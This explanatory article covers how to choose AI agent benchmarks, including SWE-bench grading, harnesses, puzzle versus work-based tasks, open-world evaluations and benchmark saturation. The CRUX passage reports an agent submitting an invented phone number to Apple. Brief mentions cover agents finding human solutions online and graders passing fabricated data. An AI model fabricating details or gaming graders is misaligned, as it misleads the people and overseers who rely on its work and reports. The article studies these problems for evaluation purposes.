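# How to choose benchmarks for AI agents: practical tasks, room for improvement, browsing and tool use, and no fixed tools

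## What is an AI agent benchmark, and what must an evaluator choose?

An AI agent benchmark is a set of tasks, with a way of grading attempts at them, used to measure how well an AI agent gets work done. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act over many steps, running a command, reading the result and picking the next command until it stops. A language model alone only produces text. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as the mechanism that turns this text into action. The model writes a call to a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, other software carries out the call, and the result comes back as text for the model to read.

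An agent benchmark gives an AI agent tasks to carry out and checks the outcome, which may be a repaired program, a changed database record or a fact that the agent had to find on the web. Older tests of language models mostly pair a question with a correct answer. The main score on an agent benchmark is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes according to the grader. Dozens of these benchmarks exist and almost nobody runs them all, so evaluators have to choose.

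### One task from start to finish

A software repair task is a good example of how a benchmark works. Projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, keep their files in a repository. A user who finds a fault writes an issue describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the files, and the project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. Most serious projects also keep tests, which are short programs that run the code and check that it works correctly.

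To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded any candidate where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One of them comes from `requests`, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. To request a page, a program sends the server the word GET. When a program supplied that word as raw bytes, a line in `sessions.py` converted it to text incorrectly, adding a letter b and quotation marks. The server did not recognise the result and returned a "404 Not Found" error. The person who reported the issue was not sure whether the fault lay in `requests` or in another library that relied on it.

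The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the benchmark withholds the tests and the human programmer's fix, called the gold patch, for use in grading. Finding the code to change is a good part of the work, since the average codebase in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

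*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints a complete run on this task, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo issued ten commands. The model searched for `sessions.py`, got two matches, and opened the one that wasn't a leftover copy in a build directory. The file had 671 lines and the viewer shows at most 100 at a time, so the model searched inside the file for the name of the faulty conversion, found it on line 428 and jumped there. It then added three lines: a comment, a check for whether the word had arrived as bytes, and an instruction to decode it into text if so. To test the repair, the model created a small script, filled it with code that sent a request to a public test website with GET in bytes, and ran it. The site returned status 200, meaning success. The model then deleted the script and submitted its change.

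The grader then applies the agent's change to a copy of the repository and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent does not see the tests, and both groups must pass. They did in this run, so the task counted as solved.

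The human programmer used a helper function already in `requests`, while the agent wrote the same logic again. Yang and colleagues note that the duplication could make the code harder to maintain, but the unit tests used for grading cannot detect this difference in style.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a nearly correct fix scores the same as a blank submission. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, where one section of a page came out in the wrong format when a certain setting was on. The model edited the correct function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The attempt failed because a hidden test switched the setting off.

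### The parts behind a score

The `requests` run had five parts. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. The environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on, was the repository on a Linux computer. The tools were the commands the model could call, such as the file search and the editor. The grader was the two groups of tests. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, was everything else around the model, including the instructions, the handling of memory and the rules for stopping. The tools are also part of the harness. SWE-agent's harness, for instance, shortens all but the last five results to one line each, so the model has less old output to read. Yang and colleagues also set it to submit whatever edits existed once a run had cost $4.

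Harnesses for the same kind of task can be very different. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reviews several for software repair. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. RepairAgent allows different tools at different stages of the job. Agentless gives the model little freedom and has it follow a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Some benchmarks come with predefined tools, which are tools that the benchmark supplies and the agent's developer cannot change, such as a function that cancels a customer's booking.

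A published agent score always reflects more than the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, for example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent of tasks with SWE-agent's tools and 11 percent with a plain command line. The score also depends on the environment and the grader.

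Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows that a benchmark score depends on many small decisions, including which tasks to run. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI released in 2024 after software developers had screened the original tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. AI companies have also left out some tasks, running 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so two scores under the same name may not cover the same tasks. The effect is probably small here, since Epoch AI calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would change one model's score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

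The environment needs more care. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the project history that follows each issue, because an agent could find the human fix there. These measures prevent cheating, but they also limit what an honest agent can do. For example, the script that tested the `requests` repair contacted a public website, so it would have failed without network access.

Epoch AI's instructions also tell the model not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function to tidy the code, update the visible tests to match, and then fail because the hidden tests still call the old name. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its environments and its limits on how much text a model may process. When it reran key models, their performance improved significantly.

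Graders vary at least as much as harnesses do, and Anthropic sorts them into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A second language model can apply a written rubric to open-ended work, but its verdicts vary and someone has to check them against human judgment. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A grader should also check the actual outcome, such as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database when an agent says it has booked a flight.

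Finally, the evaluator must choose how many tries to allow and how to count them. This affects the score because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, the probability that at least one of three independent tries succeeds, written pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The probability that all three succeed, written pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about pass@3, but a company putting the agent in front of customers should look at pass^3. The SWE-agent figures above are pass@1, meaning one try per task.

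### Choosing from what exists

Designing a benchmark and choosing one are different jobs. A designer writes or collects the tasks, builds the environment and decides what the grader checks. *SWE-bench*'s filtering of 90,000 pull requests was design work. An evaluator takes all this as given, but can choose which benchmark to use, leave out broken tasks, and select the model, the limits and, where the benchmark permits, the harness. If the tests are wrong, the evaluator is mostly stuck with them.

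*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports results for 54 benchmarks, each with 16 combinations of model and harness. Its statistical analysis found that the scores overlap so much that they provide far less information than 54 independent benchmarks would. An evaluator who runs a few well-chosen benchmarks may not lose much information.

In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) chose three benchmarks with different kinds of tasks, because they wanted to know whether one agent with a small set of general tools could match agents built for a single kind of work. SWE-bench Multimodal consists of repairs to JavaScript projects, often with screenshots of the fault. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, reading unusual file types and some programming. The Agent Company simulates a software firm with internal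 websites and colleagues. In one task, the agent must find a survey about drinks on the firm's file server and tell the HR manager which three were most popular.

The chosen benchmarks were useful partly because they showed which agents could not compete. SWE-agent cannot browse the public web, which rules out much of GAIA, and the specialised GAIA agents could typically write only Python, which does not help with JavaScript. Soni and colleagues also had to choose which agents to compare with their own. They included only agents whose code was public, leaving out entries on GAIA's public ranking that scored up to 77 percent without published details. Their own agent scored 51 percent, so whether it counts as the best depends on which agents are included.

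### What the choice is for

Which benchmark is right depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Four purposes cover most cases.

Evaluators who want to track progress over time need to keep the set-up fixed, or at least make any change visible. After its February 2026 upgrade, Epoch AI removed the older results from its default chart, because a line through the old and new results would have mixed gains from better models with gains from a better harness.

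Others compare agent designs, and the natural method is to hold the model constant and vary the harness, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that these comparisons must also control for cost, since an agent can often raise its score just by trying again. On a set of short programming problems, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the best elaborate agents and a simple retry strategy, though one elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much.

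A company deciding which product to buy needs a different kind of evaluation from a researcher who wants to know which changes to training or architecture help. Kapoor and colleagues call the first "downstream evaluation" and the second "model evaluation." A researcher has reason to leave out dollar prices, because prices fall and the measurement should stay the same. A buyer needs the actual price, and a technical substitute for it can mislead. For example, the French company Mistral advertised the efficiency of its models by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) active at one time. On that measure, one of its models looked about as cheap as a rival from Meta, but one provider charged twice as much for the Mistral model.

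The last purpose is to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking catastrophic risks, and in 2024 the company used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model could act autonomously enough to call for extra caution under that policy. An overly harsh grader is especially harmful here because rejecting correct solutions makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI also argued that such an assessment should allow for better harnesses that outsiders build later. This is a reason to use the strongest harness available, whereas an evaluator comparing two models would rather give both the same one.

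### The four criteria

Across these purposes, four criteria recur when people choose agent benchmarks. Each answers a question about what a score would be worth.

1. The tasks should be practical tasks, which someone does or would pay for outside testing, and not puzzles such as card games or riddles. *Would a higher score mean a more useful agent?*
2. The best agents should still score well below the ceiling. *Can the benchmark tell a better agent from a good one?*
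3. The tasks should require browsing and the use of tools. *Does the score measure what the agent can find out and do, or only what the model already knows?*
4. The benchmark should leave the choice of tools to the agent's developer. *Does the score describe the agent as people would actually build it?*

These four criteria are working practice, not an official standard. In their summary of *AI Agents That Matter* on a Princeton University web page, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the field had yet to establish best practices for agent benchmarks. Lists published since then come mainly from benchmark designers and only partly match the four criteria. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) asks for tasks that are valid, varied in the tools they require, and difficult enough to distinguish between agents. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) lists realistic relevance, challenge and ease of validation. Unlike the four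 criteria, both lists include the requirement that a grader can check the result reliably.

Benchmark designers disagree about whether agents should all use the same tools. The published principles of *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that assist with scientific research, call for standard tools so that differences in scores reflect the agents' ability and not their equipment. This conflicts with the fourth criterion, no fixed tools. Realistic tasks have much wider support. *AstaBench* and *LiveAgentBench* both require them, and a 2024 survey, *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures*, criticized many agent benchmarks for still consisting of logic puzzles and video games.

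## Why do evaluators prefer practical work to puzzles?

Evaluators prefer practical tasks because people use an agent's score to predict how well it would do at work. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to this because puzzles, meaning small, closed, artificial problems with explicit rules, leave out much of what makes work difficult: messy data, missing information, length, and mistakes that have consequences.

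AgentBench, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023, shows what evaluators were objecting to. It was an early attempt to test language models as agents in many settings, with eight environments. Some involve things that people do at a computer, such as running commands on a Linux system, querying a database, shopping online or navigating websites. But the agent also plays a card game and solves lateral-thinking puzzles, in which it asks yes-or-no questions to work out the explanation for a strange story. The overall score combines all eight environments, so a model can raise it by getting better at puzzles. A company that wants an agent to look after its databases would learn more from the database result than from the overall score.

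### Does the argument hold?

A company choosing an AI product wants a forecast of how well it will perform at work, but some evaluators have a different goal. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third benchmark in the series, describes the goal as measuring the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. How well a model fills in expense forms doesn't matter for that purpose.

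Card games and riddles leave out the hard parts of work, but this is less true of newer puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games in which the agent has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things, so missing information is central to the test. The games still have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Practical benchmarks leave things out too. For example, an agent that breaks the code in a SWE-bench task harms nobody, and someone had already solved the problem before the test began.

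Puzzle scores could still predict how well a model does a job even if puzzles omit most of that job. A typing test leaves out nearly everything an office assistant does, but it can still help an employer pick one. Testing this takes data, and scores from July to September 2026 allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of models, runs AutomationBench-AA, its version of a business workflow benchmark from the software company Zapier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists puzzle scores for three of the same models. In ARC-AGI-2, the older of the two puzzle sets below, the model infers a rule from a few examples.

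| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 67.1% | 2.1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% | 69% |

Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored two points apart on business workflows but almost 98 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Grok also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the workflows but lost to it on both sets of puzzles. The puzzle scores would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing an agent for office work.

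The comparison covers only three models, and AutomationBench-AA is itself only a stand-in for work. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on everything in the table, and it gained about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office assignments. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and on its usual scale a 90-point lead means winning about 63 percent of comparisons. That is solid progress, but much smaller than the gain in the puzzle score.

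### What puzzles are good for

Puzzles have advantages that practical tasks can't easily match, especially for a researcher who wants to know what a model can do and why it fails.

One advantage of puzzles is that evaluators can control their difficulty. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game, so a model's failure could not be due to an impossible task. Evaluators rarely have that assurance with practical tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers wrote the issues and tests in software repositories to work with one another, often over long discussions, and that the description of a problem does not always match the tests later used to grade solutions.

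Grading a game is also exact and needs no judge, because software records whether the agent finished a level and how many actions it took. ARC Prize compares that count with the median among the people who completed the level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average, although ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even once it could win the games.

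Puzzle designers can also make new games when the old ones leak. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and ARC Prize keeps some of them private. Solutions are harder to hide when tasks come from finished work. In *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gave an agent tasks from public code repositories. METR had to exclude several runs because the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub.

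Finally, a puzzle can isolate one ability. An agent may fail an office task because it reasoned badly or for some trivial reason. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, describe an agent that got stuck on many tasks because it could not close a welcome message on a file-sharing site. ARC-AGI-3's games have no such messages to close and need almost no prior knowledge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games isolate abstract reasoning while still testing agents on the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks involve.

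Grok 4.6 scored 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games but 67 percent on the business workflows. Agents can evidently do much office work without the ability the games measure, perhaps because office work resembles what they were trained on. The games may matter more for work that really is new, but we can't tell from the workflow scores.

Scores on puzzles can also rise quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 percent. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in July, and GPT-6 scored close to 100 percent in September. GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November.

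The September result depended heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Google's and Anthropic's best models also scored above 97 percent, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leaders, a problem that practical benchmarks have too. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove general intelligence, and it does not treat this result as proof.

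### Which work do the benchmarks cover?

Evaluators who choose practical tasks still have to decide whose work to test, and so far they have mostly tested programmers' work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market.

They started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job, and used it to build two maps. One covers fields of work, from broad job families down to single duties such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other covers skills that recur across jobs, such as getting information. They then used GPT-5 to match each task's instructions to all the relevant entries on both maps. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks, adding tasks five at a time until new ones contributed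 little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks to label. Two people checked the labels for 90 tasks, and agreement was around 90 percent. The comparison also used government figures on employment and pay.

Computing and mathematics, which here mostly means programming, dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6 percent of US employment. Management work is 88 percent digital but makes up only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70 percent digital but makes up 0.3 percent. The tasks also disproportionately involve getting information and working with computers, and rarely involve dealing with other people, which almost every job requires.

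Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to convenience. Benchmark designers favour work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the evaluator. A law firm needs legal tasks, so an average weighted to match the US labour market wouldn't help it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that programming may also deserve extra attention because software can do work in many other fields. Still, their findings make it hard to generalise from a high score on practical tasks to work as a whole. SWE-bench consists entirely of real problems, but it touches only 13 percent of the job families in the study.

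The study proposes three principles for designing benchmarks. Coverage means testing neglected fields where people already work on computers, such as management and law, or covering many fields at once. Realism and complexity means keeping the parts of a job that simplified tasks leave out. In the sample, 27 percent of tasks needed only one skill, and tasks written by people tended to involve more fields and skills than automatically generated ones. Granular evaluation means scoring the steps within a task as well as the final result.

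To show what finer scoring could offer, Wang and colleagues broke recorded agent runs into steps and sorted the pieces of work by complexity, counted as the number of steps each contains. If SR(k) is an agent's success rate on work of complexity k, and H is the lowest success rate a user would accept, then

autonomy level = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H.

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of one-step tasks, 82 percent of two-step tasks and 60 percent of three-step tasks, a user who needs 80 percent reliability can give it two steps at a time and check the work in between. Agents' actual success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, one of their strongest areas. An overall pass rate would not show that drop.

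### How work-based benchmarks get and grade their tasks

The most direct way to get practical tasks is to write them. For *The Agent Company*, Xu and colleagues looked for jobs with many workers and high pay, and dropped those with a lot of physical labour, such as nursing. They chose to simulate a software company because such a firm also employs managers, finance staff and administrators. A language model plays the agent's colleagues. Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours producing 175 tasks, drawing on O\*NET's lists of duties, their own experience and suggestions from language models.

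Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. Short programs check most of them, and a language model judges the less clear-cut ones. The benchmark reports how many tasks an agent finishes completely, along with a score that gives partial credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four gets 0.375, so finishing the job is worth far more than nearly finishing it.

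Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Xu and colleagues' tests, completing 30.3 percent of the tasks at a cost of more than $4 each. That model dates from 2025, and current agents would probably do much better. Some of the qualitative findings may last longer. Agents did worse at administrative and financial tasks than at programming, although most people would find the programming harder. One task also revealed a failure that a card game would not have, when an agent that could not find the right person to ask on the chat system gave another user that person's name.

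Xu and colleagues admit that their tasks have limits. They kept the tasks fairly straightforward so that programs could check the results, and they came up with most of them by introspection, so the tasks may not match what happens in actual companies.

OpenAI's GDPval stays closer to professional output by requiring the model to produce a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar piece of work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI started with the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product and chose the highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in each, ending up with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and scores the model's work as a win, a tie or a loss.

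Expert judgment is a more demanding test than a checklist because the expert can object to anything. Scores on GDPval have still risen quickly. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's early finding that experts rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs at least as good as the professional's. In December 2025, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. The public leaderboard reports scores both with and without ties counted as successes, so anyone comparing results should check which score is being used.

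Companies that already use agents are another source of tasks. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven of them to build *AlphaEval*, a benchmark of 94 tasks based on the companies' requirements. The tasks deliberately keep the vagueness of the original requests. Grading methods include automated tests, reference answers, written rubrics and language models acting as judges. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. Average scores by field ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so results need to be examined by field even when the tasks come from real business requests.

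Companies want this kind of test. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63 percent had little confidence that model updates were improving those products. But a company in another line of business can learn only a limited amount from 94 tasks supplied by seven other companies. It may do better to copy the method and turn its own requirements into tasks that software can run and grade.

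### When the task is realistic but the grader is not

A practical task can still produce an unrealistic score. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR ran the human programmers' tests on the agent's code, and also had people read the code and judge whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work.

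The agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found that none could be merged as they stood. Of the four that had passed, all had inadequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken.

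Four passing submissions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the reviewers were METR staff, not maintainers of the projects. Both projects also have high standards that a quick internal script would not need to meet. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, covering 95 tasks and five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

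Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model whose changes were approved 34 percent of the time, half as often as the human ones, would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

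METR's study shows that a 60 percent pass rate does not mean an agent can finish 60 percent of such jobs without help. METR does not conclude that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

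Graders can miss incorrect data as well as poor code style. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, another benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, an agent could submit altered or made-up data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that corrupted the data and passed all six tests. One additional check caught all three.

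The fault is easy to fix once someone notices it. An evaluator can look for it before running anything by listing what the recipient of the work would need, then seeing which of those things the grader checks.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers have concluded that the most realistic tasks do not fit into a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a benchmark's requirements distort scores in both directions. Its designer has to specify each task precisely and make the outcome automatically checkable. Developers can train models on tasks with those same properties, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail when a CAPTCHA blocks it or when nobody can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks.

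Kapoor and colleagues' alternative to ordinary benchmarks is to give an agent one long task, or a handful, in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single number. GDPval comes close to this when experts do the grading, but many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version that uses a language model as the judge. Kapoor and colleagues regard that version as closer to an ordinary benchmark.

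In April 2026 the group launched CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly. For the first one, it asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy. The group wanted to see whether the agent could handle everything else that publishing required, including security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with its own Mac, email and developer accounts. The researchers spent about eight hours setting this up and did two practice runs before the real one.

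The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to economise, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by using shorter memory files and handing the checks to helper agents.

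The agent made two significant errors. It lost track of login details the researchers had given it, and someone had to step in. It also gave Apple an invented phone number, which neither Apple nor the researchers noticed at the time. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers stepped in four other times, each because of Apple's rules or faults in their own set-up.

A benchmark would probably have recorded this run as a single pass. The detailed record is much more useful. The group used it to warn Apple, four weeks before publishing, that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. The record also showed that an agent may make something up when it could have asked.

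One success like this doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that manages the task only one time in five would still sometimes succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations are no good for comparing models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. A buyer choosing between two agents therefore still needs a benchmark. Nobody can repeat the test exactly either, because the web and Apple's procedures keep changing. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone, and the record of a long run may be too large to read in full.

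CRUX's later work on AI research partly addressed the concern about single runs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of research might hold back progress. R&D World reported that the agents had six days and budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, which received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The full paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, lists failures that a test suite would probably miss, including poor judgement of what is worth publishing and an inability to back out of dead ends. The same failures appeared when the researchers repeated the work with a second model and harness, which makes a fluke less likely, though two case studies cannot show how agents would do on other research questions.

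## When is a benchmark saturated, and why does it matter?

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the highest attainable score that nobody can reliably tell them apart. That score is often below 100 percent, because some tasks are broken or have graders that reject correct work. A saturated benchmark can't rank the leading agents, so it is little help to a buyer comparing them. It also no longer shows what those agents can't do, which matters to anyone judging whether a model is dangerous. These problems need different remedies, and one good way to restore the ranking makes it even harder to see what the agents can't do.

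### Losing the upper bound

AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it fails at tasks a dangerous model would pass. Those failures put an upper bound on the released model's ability. Once a model passes nearly every task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least what the hardest tasks require, but not how much more.

Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model reached the top of the tests that the company had used to rule out a higher danger level for earlier models, so Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They may well have been right, but outsiders have more reason to trust a model's failure on a test than a developer's survey of its own staff.

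METR's suite of software tasks had the same problem, and the effect is easier to measure there. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, then fits a curve to each agent's results showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, and doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work unattended for that long.

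To find the crossing point, METR needs some tasks the agent passes and some harder ones it fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. METR has been running out of the harder ones. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for recent models more precise. Its progress report for February 2026 already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

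Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. That left very few failures to limit the upper end of the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

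In March 2026, METR noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was therefore more than twice as long as any of METR's tasks. With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend on the choice of curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

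Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would alone take 3,200 hours of work. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a new suite may be nearly saturated by the time it is ready.

METR has now added such tasks anyway. In the organisation's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments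 and did worse than people.

With these failures, METR has something to measure again. They also show a specific limit of current models in AI research, where choosing a good experiment matters as much as coding it. But METR's staff had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves, which takes far more effort than running a test script.

### Which tasks tell agents apart?

Tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails are of little use for ranking agents. If 10 of 20 agents pass a task, it separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs of agents. If 19 pass, it separates only 19 pairs, and if all pass or all fail, it separates none. In general, when a share p of N agents passes, the task separates N² × p(1 − p) pairs, which is largest at p = 0.5.

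Item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, leads to the same expression. A common version of the theory assumes that the chance p of passing a task rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), so a small gain in ability raises the chance of passing most when that chance is 50 percent. When an agent already passes 98 percent of the time, the same gain barely raises its pass rate, so the improvement is hard to detect.

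Based on this, Ndzomga (2026) proposed in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that new agents be run only on tasks with past pass rates between 30 and 70 percent. At the edges of that range, p(1 − p) is still 0.21, which is 84 percent of the maximum. The aim was to save money. A single run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, and Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing agents on nine benchmarks for their public ranking, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

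To test the proposal, Ndzomga took published results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. He selected tasks based on some of the agents' results, then checked whether those tasks ranked the remaining agents in the same order as the full benchmark. He measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

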